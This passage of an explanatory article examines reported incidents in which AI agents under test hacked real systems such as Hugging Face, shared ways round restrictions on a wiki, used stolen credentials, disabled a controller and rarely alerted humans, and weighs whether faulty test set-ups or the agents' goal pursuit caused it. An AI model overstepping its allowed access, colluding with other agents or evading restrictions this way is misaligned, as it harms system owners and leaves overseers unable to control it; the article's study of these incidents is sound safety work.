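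METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. OpenAI's training helps explain this cooperation, since the company trains its models to work together through an official tool. It had also trained the research model for persistence, and found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

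The agents' judgment was much worse than their technical skill. They based the whole effort on a check that did not exist, and many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. As far as METR could tell, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They also made confident but wrong predictions about when their computers would next restart. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records, and warns that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

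An agent that is good at getting past obstacles but bad at judging whether it should is more likely to cause an accident than to carry out a carefully planned disaster.

### No sign of an aim to destroy

None of these reports describes physical damage or an agent that set out to destroy something for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). METR describes an agent that obtained a key it could have used to restart or delete some of Hugging Face's running machines. The agent held back on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials. Another agent asked the group whether it should email a researcher for access to private data, and dropped the idea after a veto.

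Such restraint was rare. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. It found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

These findings also cannot establish what the agents would have done with access to something more dangerous, because METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have been willing to do worse. Agents can also cause harm without aiming to destroy anything. On 4 July the agents put OpenAI's package service out of action by overusing it, and the Claude agent in Forescout's experiment disabled a controller while trying to gain lasting control of it. A shared software service is fairly easy to restore, but similar carelessness with a boiler or a chemical reactor could injure people if the protection system did not stop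 it.

### Badly built tests, or the way damage would happen

Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning a problem with the model's aims. The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. LeCun goes further and says the agents in the summer's incidents only did what people had asked.

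This reading fits much of the evidence. The testers had switched off safeguards, some tasks had no legitimate solution, and Claude's instructions were false. Hacking tests often contain realistic companies, so a realistic target did not prove that Claude had left the simulation. According to OpenAI's preliminary tests, the tendency to break into systems outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software that the company uses in its products.

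Other people accept most of these facts and find them more worrying. They think unintended damage would come from an agent pursuing its assigned goal by any route that works. Hinton argues that an AI system able to set its own subgoals will tend to seek control, which would not require malice either. AISI thinks that its agent acted to complete the task and that the deception was a by-product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's description.

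The Hugging Face case supports this second reading best, because the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. For example, it had told an agent to give a social media post a particular time, on a site with no function for setting one. The agent gained full control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. During one of the training runs used to make the research model, agents began to probe systems outside their task more often.

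The Mythos 5 package fits the first reading better, because Claude had written that publishing it on the real internet would be wrong and acted on a false belief. Opus 4.7 falls somewhere in between.

The dispute matters less for physical damage than it may seem, because even if bad set-ups were the whole cause, industry has plenty of them, including forgotten modems, accounts with excessive permissions and utilities that do not know what their AI systems can change. An automatic shutdown that protects people might also be an obstacle for an agent told to keep a plant running. No such case appears in these reports, and most language-model agents would still need several steps to gain control of a valve, but agents in these tests took several unauthorised steps to reach their goals.

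### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful evidence would come from experiments that change one condition at a time and count how often agents take unauthorised actions. These actions should nearly stop once the test set-up is corrected if the tests were the main cause, but continue if the main cause is how agents pursue goals.

| Change to the set-up | Evidence so far for blaming the tests | Evidence so far for blaming the agents |
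|---|---|---|
| Make every task solvable | Nearly all the tasks discussed before the Hugging Face attack were ones no model has solved | In some AISI runs, agents overstepped although they had what they needed to solve the task |
| Make clear which systems are real and off limits | Anthropic's research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real | Opus 4.7 continued, as did most of the agents attacking Hugging Face |
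| Give the agents ordinary work | All but one of the four incidents came from hacking tests | The agents that posted on the German wiki were doing web research |

The wiki case deserves more attention because nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. According to Machine, the agents used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites. The researchers who found the posts could not see the agents' reasoning, so their motive is less certain than in the Hugging Face case.

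Anthropic hopes that more advanced models will respond more appropriately when a target is real. But in an AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One result for each company isn't enough to show whether more advanced models behave better, especially as the models faced different situations, so more comparisons between models would also help.

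Rates from ordinary use would be even more valuable. The Decoder reported that by the summer METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Even a low rate could matter. If agents overstepped in 1% of hard tasks under test conditions, and production safeguards cut that rate a hundredfold, a million such tasks would still produce about 100 cases. An average rate could also mislead because incidents can spread between agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others within hours.

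METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, but it could do neither fully in this case. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand records, but it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the hacking, so METR could not query it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from testing whether the same agents would have left Hugging Face alone if their tasks had been possible.
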